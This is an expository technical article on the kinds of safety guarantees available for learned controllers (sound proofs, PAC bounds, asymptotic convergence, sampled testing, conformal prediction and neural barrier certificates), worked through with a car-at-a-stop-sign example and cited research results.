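# Probably Approximately Correct and Asymptotic Guarantees for Learned Controllers

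## What a guarantee for a learned controller claims

A learned controller is a rule that maps observations to control actions and is learned from data rather than written by engineers. It is often a neural network, which might, for example, take camera images and speed as input and output a braking or steering command. Engineers use learned controllers where a good rule is hard to write down, but nobody can confirm that the finished rule is safe by reading it. Instead, engineers can sometimes obtain a guarantee, which is a mathematical statement about the controller's behaviour, proved from stated assumptions.

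Guarantees for learned controllers take three main forms. A sound proof covers every case that a mathematical model of the system allows. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee gives an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence. An asymptotic guarantee describes where a learning process ends up as its data or computation grows without limit. All three are theorems, but they make different claims, and they can all hold for the same controller.

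### A car and a stop sign

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) uses a small teaching example that shows the difference. A car at position x drives toward a stop sign at position m, with velocity v, maximum acceleration A and maximum braking force b. It cannot roll backward, and its controller chooses a new acceleration at short intervals. The car must never pass the sign, so x ≤ m must always hold.

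The controller, the car and the road together form a closed loop. A braking command changes the speed, the new speed changes what the controller observes next, and a small misjudgment at one step carries over into later steps. One execution of the loop from a starting state is called a run, or trajectory. A specification states precisely which runs are acceptable, and here it requires x ≤ m throughout. A car that stays parked also meets this specification, so a useful controller needs another goal, such as coming to rest near the line. The system model describes the physical side mathematically. For this car, it consists of two differential equations, which make velocity the rate of change of position and acceleration the rate of change of velocity, plus the limits on braking and accelerating.

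Any proof about the car is a proof about a model of it. Fulton and colleagues write that formal proofs for such systems usually assume that the system knows the positions and speeds that matter for safety, that the designer knows how every agent on the road might act, and that the equations of motion are accurate enough. In a real car, the software has to estimate m from camera images. If it places the sign ten metres too far down the road, even a flawless proof of x ≤ m guarantees only that the car will not pass that wrong position.

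Learning theorists mostly use a more abstract model, the Markov decision process (MDP). *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines an MDP as a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state, and a function P that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The car can be modeled this way by dividing distance and speed into a grid, with each cell as a state and braking, coasting and accelerating as the actions. The probabilities in P then account for wet patches and worn brakes.

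A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses actions in an MDP, so a controller is a policy. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into an ordinary random process, in which every set of runs has a probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a policy, J(π), as the probability that a run satisfies the specification, and J* as the best value that any policy can reach. In reinforcement learning, the learner knows the states and actions but not P, so it has to find out what its actions do by trying them, usually in a simulator.

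Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, makes specifications short. G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the stop-sign requirement is G(x ≤ m). "The car eventually stops" is F stopped, and "the car eventually stops for good" is F G stopped.

### Three claims about the same car

A sound proof about the car has this form:

For every run ζ that the model allows, ζ satisfies G(x ≤ m).

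The statement involves no probability or data. It covers all permitted starting states, all sequences of control choices and all lengths of time. Fulton and colleagues' version assumes an inequality under which the car starts slowly enough to stop by braking, and it lets the controller accelerate only while a similar inequality holds. If the model itself includes chance, a sound proof may instead establish an upper bound on the probability of a violation. That bound is a theorem about the model, so an unlucky sample cannot make it false.

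A PAC guarantee about the car has one probability inside another:

P over data [ P over runs (the car passes the sign) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability ranges over future runs and the outer one over the data sets that the engineers might have collected. For example, in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) assume that the engineer knows the equations of motion but not the distribution of the disturbances, which for the car might be gusts of wind and changes in road grip. The engineer collects a finite number of disturbance samples and runs a certification procedure on them. With confidence at least 1 − δ, if the procedure accepts, the system stays in its safe set for k steps with probability at least 1 − ε. A procedure that never accepts anything would also meet this definition, so engineers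 can only learn how often a method accepts by trying it on examples.

PAC guarantees also exist for performance. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. Because the best possible policy may itself perform badly, a policy that meets this guarantee need not be safe.

The idea goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. Valiant studied concept recognition rather than control, and asked when a program could learn a whole class of logical rules from examples in a feasible number of steps. The learner sees examples drawn from a fixed but arbitrary distribution and must, with high probability, produce a rule that errs on only a small fraction of examples from that same distribution. Valiant illustrates this with an urn of marbles of S different types in unknown proportions.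 Drawing 2h(S + ln h) marbles is enough to ensure, with probability above 99 percent, that the types seen account for all but 1 percent of the urn, where h = 100 sets both percentages. For ten types, this is about 2,920 draws, however many marbles the urn holds.

The guarantee requires samples that are independent and drawn from a single distribution (i.i.d.), and future cases must come from that distribution too. Traffic can violate these conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions the possibility that human drivers will drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, in which case a failure rate that engineers measured beforehand might no longer hold. The formula would still be correct, but only for traffic as it was when the engineers measured it.

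An asymptotic guarantee concerns a learner that keeps revising its policy:

P [ J(πₙ) → J* as n → ∞ ] = 1

Here πₙ is the policy after n rounds of learning, and the probability is over infinite histories of learning. This definition comes from Palasamudram and colleagues. It puts no limit on how bad πₙ may be for any particular n, so a buyer who receives the policy from round n can conclude nothing definite about it from the guarantee. Performance may also be poor in the limit. If the car starts too fast for its brakes, J* for the stop-sign specification is low, and a learner that converges to J* still satisfies the theorem. In one of Palasamudram and colleagues' benchmarks, the best achievable probability of reaching the target is 0, and their algorithm correctly finds a policy that scores 0.

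The classic theorem of this type is about Q-learning, which estimates, for each state and action, the total future reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each trial, the learner moves that estimate part of the way toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, a look-up table stores a separate entry for every state and action, and every action is tried infinitely many times in every state. They concede that the last condition may seem strong, but observe that no method could be sure of finding an optimal policy with less. The look-up table condition is harder to meet for modern controllers that use neural networks, and Watkins had already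 shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly with representations other than a table.

### Why ε and δ are different risks

ε and δ are both small numbers that stand for something going wrong, and it is tempting to treat them as one. Valiant's definition does so, using 1/h for both, though Valiant adds that two independent parameters would be more precise. For a controller the distinction has practical weight.

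Suppose a manufacturer collects data once, obtains a guarantee with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, and installs the controller in 10,000 cars. (A real car would need a much smaller ε, but this value keeps the arithmetic simple.) If the data were representative, at most about one approach in a hundred ends past the line, and the failures are scattered over the fleet. If the data were unrepresentative, which had at most one chance in a thousand, the claim is false for all 10,000 cars, and the guarantee sets no limit on how often they fail. More driving does not average out this error, because it happened once, when the data were collected. The manufacturer also cannot tell from the original data which case it is in. For a single future run, the chance of failure from both sources of bad luck is at most ε + δ, but this sum does not show that all the cars in a fleet share the risk of unrepresentative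 data.

The two also cost very different amounts to reduce. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) states a standard bound for the scenario approach, a technique that replaces a constraint on all uncertain outcomes with the same constraint on a finite number of sampled ones. For a convex optimisation problem with n variables, a sufficient number of samples is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n)

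With n = 10 and both ε and δ at 0.01, this gives about 2,920 samples. This matches Valiant's number for ten types of marble because the two formulas are identical when ε = δ = 1/h. Tightening δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the requirement only to about 4,760, because the formula depends on the logarithm of δ, whereas tightening ε by a factor of ten raises it to about 29,200. A very high confidence level therefore takes relatively few extra samples, which is why ε is worth checking first in any PAC claim.

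### Fixed horizons and "always"

Yang and colleagues call a formula finitary if some fixed number of steps H is enough to decide whether any run satisfies it. "The car stays behind the line for the next 100 control steps" is finitary, because it can be decided after 100 steps. G(x ≤ m), which requires the car to stay behind the line forever, is not finitary, because a single overshoot refutes it but no finite number of steps can confirm it. F stopped, which requires the car to stop eventually, is not finitary either, because one stop confirms it but no finite number of steps can refute it.

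A PAC guarantee must come from finite data, which limits the properties it can cover. Yang and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning in an unknown and otherwise unrestricted MDP can have a PAC guarantee for exactly the finitary formulas, those whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. A bound on the probability of failure within k steps, however small, does not by itself bound the probability of ever failing. For example, if a car has a one in a thousand chance of overshooting each stop, independently of the others, it has about a 37 percent chance of making 1,000 stops without an overshoot, and that chance approaches zero as the number of stops grows.

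An engineer who knows more about the system can get around this problem. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) uses a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves under any disturbance within known limits. For the car, one such set is the states in which it stands still behind the line, with a controller that keeps the brakes on. Once the car is in this set, it stays there forever. The engineer can then use samples to check whether the car reaches the set within k steps without passing the sign on the way, because this question involves only finitely many steps.

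Wu and colleagues proved that, for the systems they study, if the safe region contains no invariant set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state. Their method requires the equations of motion and the range of possible disturbances, but not the probability of each disturbance. The proof that the system stays safe forever once it reaches the invariant set relies on those equations, and the samples provide only the probability of reaching it.

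### Two readings of "verifiably asymptotically correct"

The phrase "verifiably asymptotically correct" is ambiguous, and both of its meanings have real results behind them.

A guarantee can mean that a computer has checked the convergence proof. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, did this for Q-learning and for linear temporal-difference learning, a related method for estimating how good states are. Zhang used Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the ones before. This removes doubt about the mathematics but doesn't change what the theorem guarantees. A car controlled by Q-learning may still drive through a stop sign any number of times while it learns.

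On the other reading, safety holds at every moment and only performance is guaranteed in the limit. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, place a safety filter between the learner and the system. The filter passes each proposed action unless that action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can remain safe forever, in which case the filter substitutes a safe action. For the car, the filter would allow any action until the last moment at which braking still works, and then brake. They proved that every training run stays safe whatever the learner proposes, that algorithms which converge on ordinary MDPs with discounted, bounded rewards still converge with the filter in place, and that the best policy under the filter performs as well as the best safe policy overall.

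The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that training starts inside the safe set. For a real car, most of the work is justifying the first assumption. The two readings of "verifiably asymptotically correct" are compatible, because the filter theorem, if formalized in Lean, would satisfy both.

### How strong is each kind of guarantee?

In a position paper, Dalrymple and colleagues argue for what they call guaranteed safe AI, in which an AI system comes with a world model (the system model in the car example), a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification according to the model. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and these results can be placed on that scale.

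| Level | What the verifier provides |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, so that results are comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly varied contents |
| 4 | An automated search for failures that looks only at inputs and outputs |
| 5 | The same kind of search, using the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
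| 7 | Level 6 combined with the search of level 5, likely trouble spots first |
| 8 | Level 7 plus a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong. They do not argue the point at length, but the reason follows from the definitions. A verifier at level 6 or 7 will eventually find every failure, but anyone who stops it after a finite time cannot tell whether it has found them all. At level 8 the verifier can run for a finite time and report how much is left. At level 9 the true probability of failure is no greater than the number reported. Level 10 adds human readability, which they regard as dispensable for formal proofs because people can inspect the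 proof checker instead, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

Their definition of a guaranteed safe system is more lenient than this cut-off. It allows asymptotic guarantees as well as proofs and probabilistic bounds, so a system could qualify as "guaranteed safe" without a guarantee they would call strong.

Levels 6 to 8 of the scale describe a verifier that examines a finished system ever more thoroughly, whereas Watkins and Dayan's theorem describes a controller that is still changing. Both are asymptotic, but a level-6 verifier can converge to the correct conclusion that the controller is bad. PAC guarantees have no level on the scale. They resemble level 8 because they give a definite result after finitely many samples. They fall short of level 9, which requires a sound bound, meaning one that is never below the true failure probability. A PAC bound can be too low if the data were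 unlucky, which happens with probability at most δ.

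## Testing a finished controller on sampled runs

An engineer can obtain a PAC guarantee for a finished controller without knowing how it works inside. The engineer freezes the controller, draws N independent runs from the conditions in which it will operate, and counts how many violate the specification. For the car at the stop sign, each run is one approach, with its own starting speed, road surface and weather, and it violates the specification if the car passes the sign.

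### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the controller fails at a true rate p, and p is greater than ε, the highest rate the engineer will accept. One run passes with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N, which is less than (1 − ε)^N. If N is large enough that (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, a controller this bad has at most a δ chance of completing the test without a failure. Taking logarithms gives the zero-failure rule:

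N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so N is about ln(1/δ)/ε. The engineer needs 688 clean runs when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, and about 138,000 when ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.000001. As with the scenario bound, almost all of the increase comes from the smaller ε.

The number of runs needed does not depend on the controller's size or the number of state variables, so a network with a billion weights needs the same 688 runs as a rule with two weights. Testing is difficult when the allowed failure rate is very low, and cars and aircraft have to meet rates far below one in ten thousand.

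δ is the chance that a controller with a failure rate above ε passes the test, not the chance that a controller that passed has a failure rate above ε. If a company tested a thousand controllers that all failed slightly more than 1 percent of the time, about one would pass, and any that passed would still have a failure rate above 1 percent.

Good controllers often fail the test too. A controller that fails once in a thousand runs has a tenth of the failure rate that ε = 0.01 allows, but it has only a 50 percent chance of completing 688 runs without a failure.

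### Tests with failures

The engineer can plan for a few failures instead. If N runs produce k failures, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i) = δ

When k = 0, the sum is (1 − p)^N, which gives the zero-failure rule. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, a test that allows one failure needs 920 runs, and a test that allows two needs 1,119. The controller that fails once in a thousand runs passes the two-failure test about 90 percent of the time, so roughly 430 more runs than the zero-failure test needs remove most of the risk of rejecting it by chance.

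Hoeffding's inequality is simpler than the exact calculation but much looser. It guarantees that the observed failure rate falls short of the true one by w or more with probability at most e^(−2Nw²). A test with no failures then supports a failure rate of at most w once N reaches ln(1/δ)/(2w²). For w = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is 34,539 runs, fifty times the exact figure. The bound must hold for every failure rate, including rates near one half, where counts vary most, so it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. But it also applies to the average of any bounded score, such as the fraction of a task that a robot completes.

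Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, report that estimating a probability to within 0.01 either way at 95 percent confidence takes 18,445 runs with Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson. They advise against the textbook interval, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate, because its true confidence can fall below the stated level. It is useless when no run fails, because the observed failure rate and the standard error are then both zero, so the interval puts the failure rate at exactly zero however few runs there were.

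### Stopping a test early

Statistical model checking applies this kind of counting to simulated runs of an executable system model. Users often set the precision they want, and the software determines how many runs to make. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of ten tools that work this way and found that only two provably achieve the stated confidence. A common fault is to recompute an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough.

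Each time an engineer checks the results and decides whether to continue testing, an unsafe controller gets another chance to pass. Suppose an engineer plans 688 runs with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 920 runs, where one failure is allowed. Both numbers are correct for a test fixed in advance, but the option to extend raises the chance that a controller with a 1 percent failure rate passes from 0.0010 to 0.0017. Further extensions raise it again. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show that, for a standard type of confidence interval, someone free to choose when to stop can, with probability one, find a moment when the interval excludes the true value. They found the same mistake in six earlier papers on MDPs, whose correctness proofs therefore fail.

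One remedy is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score comparing two hypotheses. The score starts at 1. If the unacceptable failure rate is 1 percent and the hoped-for rate is 0.1 percent, each pass multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The engineer accepts the controller when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 1,000 for δ = 0.001.

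If the true failure rate is 1 percent or more, the expected score never rises above 1. Ville's inequality, a standard theorem, then limits the chance of the score ever reaching 1,000 to at most one in a thousand, no matter how often the engineer checks it. Being able to stop at any time requires modestly more runs. A test with no failures ends after 764 runs instead of 688, and each failure adds about 254 runs.

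Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously. On MDPs with unknown transition probabilities, where the analysis must also find the best policy, their tool needed on average one fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method. The reduction comes partly from the statistics and partly from better choices of which actions to sample.

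Saving runs matters most on hardware. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports that robotics researchers typically judge a policy on 20 to 30 physical runs. Even 30 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The paper's method ranks several policies with a test that can stop at any time, and it needed up to 50 percent fewer physical runs than earlier rigorous methods.

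### Correcting a neural safe set

Engineers can also use sampled runs to correct a learned map of where a controller is safe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assigns each starting state a value that measures how close the system comes to danger under the best possible control. States with positive values are safe. Standard methods compute the values on a grid, and the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so these methods become impractical beyond about five variables. DeepReach, a software toolbox, trains a neural network to approximate the values. The network also supplies a controller, which steers toward states with higher values. But the network makes errors, so some states with positive learned values lead to a crash.

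Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct for errors in the learned values by raising the threshold above which a state counts as safe. Their procedure draws N random starting states and simulates the controller from each. If any run reaches an unsafe state, the procedure raises the threshold to the highest learned value among the starting states of the failed runs, then draws a new batch from the states above that threshold. It stops at the first batch with no failures.

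Because every batch is new, the zero-failure rule applies to each one. A region in which more than a fraction ε of states is unsafe passes one batch with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, and the probability that such a region passes in any of R batches is at most R times that. Lin and Bansal set n = 1 in the scenario bound from the previous section. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁶, the bound gives 75,683 states per batch, about twice what the zero-failure rule would require. The extra states more than offset the added risk from the three or four batches that the procedure usually takes.

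The first test used a simulated car with three state variables and a circular obstacle, and training was deliberately stopped after 8,000 passes instead of 100,000. The procedure finished in four rounds. Of a million new starting states in the corrected region, three failed, while the guarantee allows a thousand. For three cars avoiding each other, a problem with nine variables, the correction removed 26 percent of the learned safe region, and the failure rate afterwards was five in a million. The rate was also five in a million for a rocket-landing problem with six variables.

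A single threshold for the whole map is too conservative, because one badly learned area shrinks the safe region everywhere. A follow-up paper, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023), allows some sampled states to fail and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. In the three-car problem, this enlarged the certified region by about 45 percent but lowered the certified safe share from 99.999 to 99.974 percent. In a harder rocket problem with no-go zones, no region reached the required 99.99 percent until Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes.

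ε in this work is a share of starting states under the sampling distribution, for runs of fixed length and with the simulator's equations taken as exact. The failures need not be spread evenly. In the undertrained car they clustered around one heading, so a car that usually started in that direction could fail far more often than the overall figure suggests.

### Conformal prediction

Counting failures discards information about how close each run came to failing. Conformal prediction keeps it, by turning measured errors into a safety margin. Take the car's estimate of the stop sign's position, which it computes from camera images:

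1. The engineer fixes the estimator and defines a score for each approach, such as the largest distance by which the estimate placed the sign too far away.
2. The engineer records the scores of N new approaches that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
3. The engineer sorts the scores and picks the one at rank r = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the margin q.
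4. On the next approach, the error is at most q with probability at least 1 − ε.

The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. The N old scores and the new one all come from the same distribution, so the new score is equally likely to land at any of the N + 1 ranks. The first r ranks make up at least a fraction 1 − ε of these, so the new score falls among them with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee holds however bad the estimator is, but a bad estimator makes q large, and the car then stops well short of the line. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) gives the smallest usable calibration set as (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 approaches for ε = 0.01.

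The number 99 is so much smaller than 688 because the probability in step 4 is an average over calibration sets as well as future approaches. With N = 99, the margin is the largest score in the calibration set. Some sets contain a very large error and give a margin that future errors almost never exceed, while others give one that is too small. There is a 37 percent chance (0.99⁹⁹) that future errors will exceed the margin more than 1 percent of the time. The manufacturer draws only one calibration set and installs the resulting margin in every car, so the average over sets gives it little assurance about that margin.

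The PAC form requires the margin to hold, with confidence 1 − δ, for the set that the manufacturer actually drew. If the margin is still the largest score, the requirement is (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which is the zero-failure rule and again gives 688 samples. Lin and Bansal proved that, in general, this form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario problem and leads to the same binomial bound when there are k failures in N samples.

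The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers both forms of guarantee, so a reader cannot tell from the word "conformal" alone which one a controller has. The method is also spreading beyond simulation studies of robots. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), a proof of concept, uses it in a monitor that warns test pilots of danger in advance.

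### Reusing samples for new specifications

A failure count applies to only one specification. An engineer who changes the specification has to evaluate the runs again and possibly collect new ones. *pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by certifying where the system goes and then checking specifications against that result.

The method uses signal temporal logic, which assigns each run a robustness value that is positive if the run meets the specification and grows with the margin. It fits an ellipsoid around the system's states at each time step of 1,500 training runs, and the sequence of ellipsoids forms a tube. Counting how many of 1,500 new runs leave the tube yields a PAC bound at δ = 10⁻⁹. An optimiser then finds the lowest and highest robustness possible inside the tube.

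The specification for a simulated quadrotor drone included a maximum height of 1.5 metres, a minimum height of 0.85 metres after the first second, and a speed limit. The resulting robustness interval was 0.035 to 0.131, with ε = 0.091. The whole interval is positive, so at least 90.9 percent of flights meet the specification. Bounding the robustness directly from the same number of runs gave a narrower interval and ε = 0.022, but took 6.6 seconds instead of 0.4. It would also need new runs if the height limit changed.

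The 9 percent is mostly due to the looseness of the method. Krasowski and colleagues simulated 150,000 more flights, and all of them stayed inside the robustness interval. Under the zero-failure rule, that many runs without a failure would support an ε of about 0.00014 at the same confidence. The tube is better suited to monitoring during operation. In a simulated encounter between two ships, the software shifted and rotated a precomputed tube to fit the other ship's position, and each check took 82 milliseconds on average.

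### Dependent runs, imperfect simulators and retuning

All of these bounds depend on the number of independent runs, which is easy to miscount. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, a robot performs many jobs in a row without resetting the workspace, so each job depends on what earlier jobs left behind. Treating the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty. Suppose a robot completes 688 jobs in 20 runs without a failure, and whatever causes failures affects a whole run at once. The engineer then has 20 independent samples, which at δ = 0.001 give an upper bound of 29 percent on the failure rate. Counting all 688 jobs as independent would wrongly give a bound of 1 percent.

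Simulation makes large N cheap, but the guarantee then describes the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measured how much simulated runs are worth on a real robot arm that picks up and places objects. They ran n trials both on the arm and in a matching simulation, plus many more trials in simulation only, and estimated the arm's average score as

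average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs

The second term corrects the simulator's bias, and its uncertainty depends on the number of real trials. Adding simulated runs stops helping once this uncertainty dominates, so a million simulated approaches to a stop sign cannot replace a few hundred real ones. The benefit also depends on how well simulated scores track real ones, which can only be measured with paired trials. With 60 pairs, the method reduced the number of physical trials needed for the same precision by over 25 percent at a correlation of 0.72 and by over 20 percent at 0.59. In a third setting, the correlation was −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of trials needed.

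If engineers adjust the controller after a failure and rerun the same 688 scenarios, the scenarios have become training data and the zero-failure rule no longer applies. Other bounds cover a controller chosen from the same data, but they need more samples. Testing each version on new runs solves most of the problem, but each additional attempt is another chance for a bad version to pass. If 20 bad versions are tested at δ = 0.001, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 2 percent. Testing each version at δ/20 limits that chance to 0.001 and takes 986 runs per version.

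### When conditions change after the test

The remaining assumption is that the controller will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in the test. Suppose 5 percent of the test approaches took place in rain, and the car is then used in a city where half do. The test bounds the overall failure rate at 1 percent, but if all the failures happen in rain, the car could fail on as many as 20 percent of rainy approaches, and so on 10 percent of all approaches in the new city. In general, if no situation is more than L times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most Lε. Here L is 10, so getting the bound back to 1 percent takes ten times as many test runs, about 6,900.

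If the engineer knows that the frequency of rain will change, a less demanding solution is to require 688 clean runs in rain and 688 in dry weather. The 1 percent limit then holds for any mixture of the two, with δ rising to at most 0.002. This works only for changes the engineer can anticipate and reproduce.

Some changes come from the controller itself. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. A predictor that ignores this reaction forecasts the pedestrian's path, and conformal prediction supplies a radius around the forecast that should contain the real path 90 percent of the time, with δ = 0.05. The car plans a route outside the radius. But the pedestrian moves differently in response to a new route, and the calibration data come from the old one.

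A radius calibrated once and never adjusted, at about 0.54 in the simulation's units of distance, ended up containing almost none of the real paths. Recalibrating after each change of route also fell short of 90 percent coverage in the early rounds and recovered only once the route stopped changing much. The robust version recalibrates and then enlarges the radius by the most that the pedestrian's path could shift in response to the new route. It kept 90 percent coverage throughout and settled at a radius of about 0.78, which is 44 percent larger than the fixed one and forces a longer detour.

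The robust version has a wider radius, but its bigger drawback is that it needs a starting radius known to be safe and an upper limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts to a change in the car's plan. That limit follows from the equations in a simulation, but someone would have to estimate it for real pedestrians, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as the estimate.

The size of the shift varies a lot between problems. In a second simulation, with six drones, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues found no collisions under any method, with or without the correction. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions in training, so they behaved much the same whatever route the tested drone took. The robust version ended with a radius of about 1 metre, smaller than the 1.31 metres from a single calibration. It started from a cautious value of 8 metres and kept using new data to tighten it.

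## Safety certificates checked on sampled states

Testing a controller on sampled runs measures how often it fails, but gives no reason why the other runs are safe. A certificate is a function that provides such a reason. It assigns a number to each state of the closed loop and satisfies a few inequalities, each of which concerns one state at a time. If the inequalities hold at every state, a short argument shows that the system is safe or stable without simulating any runs. Confirming that they hold everywhere is hard because a system with continuous variables has infinitely many states. Engineers can check exhaustively, which requires much more computation as the number of state variables grows, or they can check randomly sampled states and accept a weaker PAC guarantee.

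### Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and supermartingales

A barrier function B separates the states that a run can reach from the unsafe ones. For systems that follow a differential equation, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use three conditions:

- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state x
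- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state x
- B decreases along the run at every state where B(x) = 0

On a run from a starting state to an unsafe one, B would have to rise from zero or below to above zero. At the crossing, B would equal zero without decreasing, which the third condition rules out. Engineers can check that condition without solving the equation. They compute the rate of change of B by multiplying its slope in each state variable by the speed at which that variable changes, then adding the products.

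For the car at the stop sign, let B be the distance by which the car would overshoot if it braked at 6 m/s² from now on, so B = x + v²/12 − m. Suppose the brakes can deliver 8 m/s², and the controller brakes fully whenever B reaches zero. At 12 m/s, x grows by 12 metres per second while v²/12 shrinks by 16 metres per second, so B falls at 4 metres per second. B also falls at any other speed above zero, though at a different rate, and a car at rest stays where it is. The car therefore never passes the sign if B starts at or below zero.

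A Lyapunov function V proves stability: a system that starts near a target state stays near it and eventually settles there. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it decreases along every run except at the target. Since V cannot fall below zero, it must approach a limit. If that limit were above zero, the system would always stay some distance from the target. Within a bounded region, V decreases at such states by at least some fixed rate, so it would eventually fall below the limit, which is a contradiction. The limit is therefore zero, and the system settles at the target.

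Random disturbances can push any such function upward for a moment, so certificates for stochastic systems only have to decrease on average. A quantity whose expected value never rises is a supermartingale. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use a supermartingale certificate for stochastic differential equations, in which noise acts continuously. It has four conditions:

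- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state
- V(x) ≥ c at every unsafe state
- the expected rate of change of V is negative at every state that is neither unsafe nor in the goal

From any starting state, the system then reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/c, or 95 percent when c = 20. By Ville's inequality, which also limited the running score in the sequential test, V has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. The system also cannot run forever without reaching either the goal or an unsafe state, because the average value of V would eventually have to fall below zero.

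### Checking every state

For a closed loop with a neural controller, finding such a function by hand is rarely feasible. Engineers usually train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, in a loop:

1. A learner adjusts the network until the inequalities hold at a set of sampled states.
2. A verifier searches the entire state space for a state where one of them fails.
3. If the verifier finds such a counterexample, the learner adds it to the training states and tries again. If the verifier proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

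The learner can be wrong any number of times without harm, because only the verifier's result counts. But verification takes a lot of computation, and the loop is not guaranteed to end. Some verifiers also return spurious counterexamples, which add extra rounds.

Kranzlmüller et al. and Kong et al. both combine learning and verification. Their methods divide the relevant states into small cells, calculate guaranteed bounds on the certificate over each cell, and train the network to reduce the worst violation that these bounds allow. Once the training loss reaches zero, the inequalities hold at every relevant state, and no separate verification is necessary. Kong et al. also proved the converse that if a network satisfies the inequalities with some margin, its loss will reach zero once the cells are small enough.

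They then trained controllers and certificates together. For a three-variable model of the XV-15, a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft, the method produced a controller that takes the aircraft from near-hover to forward flight with a proved success probability of at least 95 percent. That took 167,411 cells and almost 23 hours.

To measure how computing time grows with the number of state variables, Kong and colleagues used a family of test systems that can have any number of them, with noise proportional to the state. The controller was a simple linear rule, so the times reflect only the search for a certificate.

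| State variables | Cells in the exhaustive check | Time, exhaustive | Time, one million sampled states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds | 92 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes | 93 seconds |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours | 31 seconds |
| 10 | not attempted | – | 94 seconds |

An earlier method that trained first and verified afterwards ran out of memory at three state variables. The times in the last column depend on the size of the certificate network and hardly at all on the number of state variables. The runs with four and five variables used smaller certificate networks.

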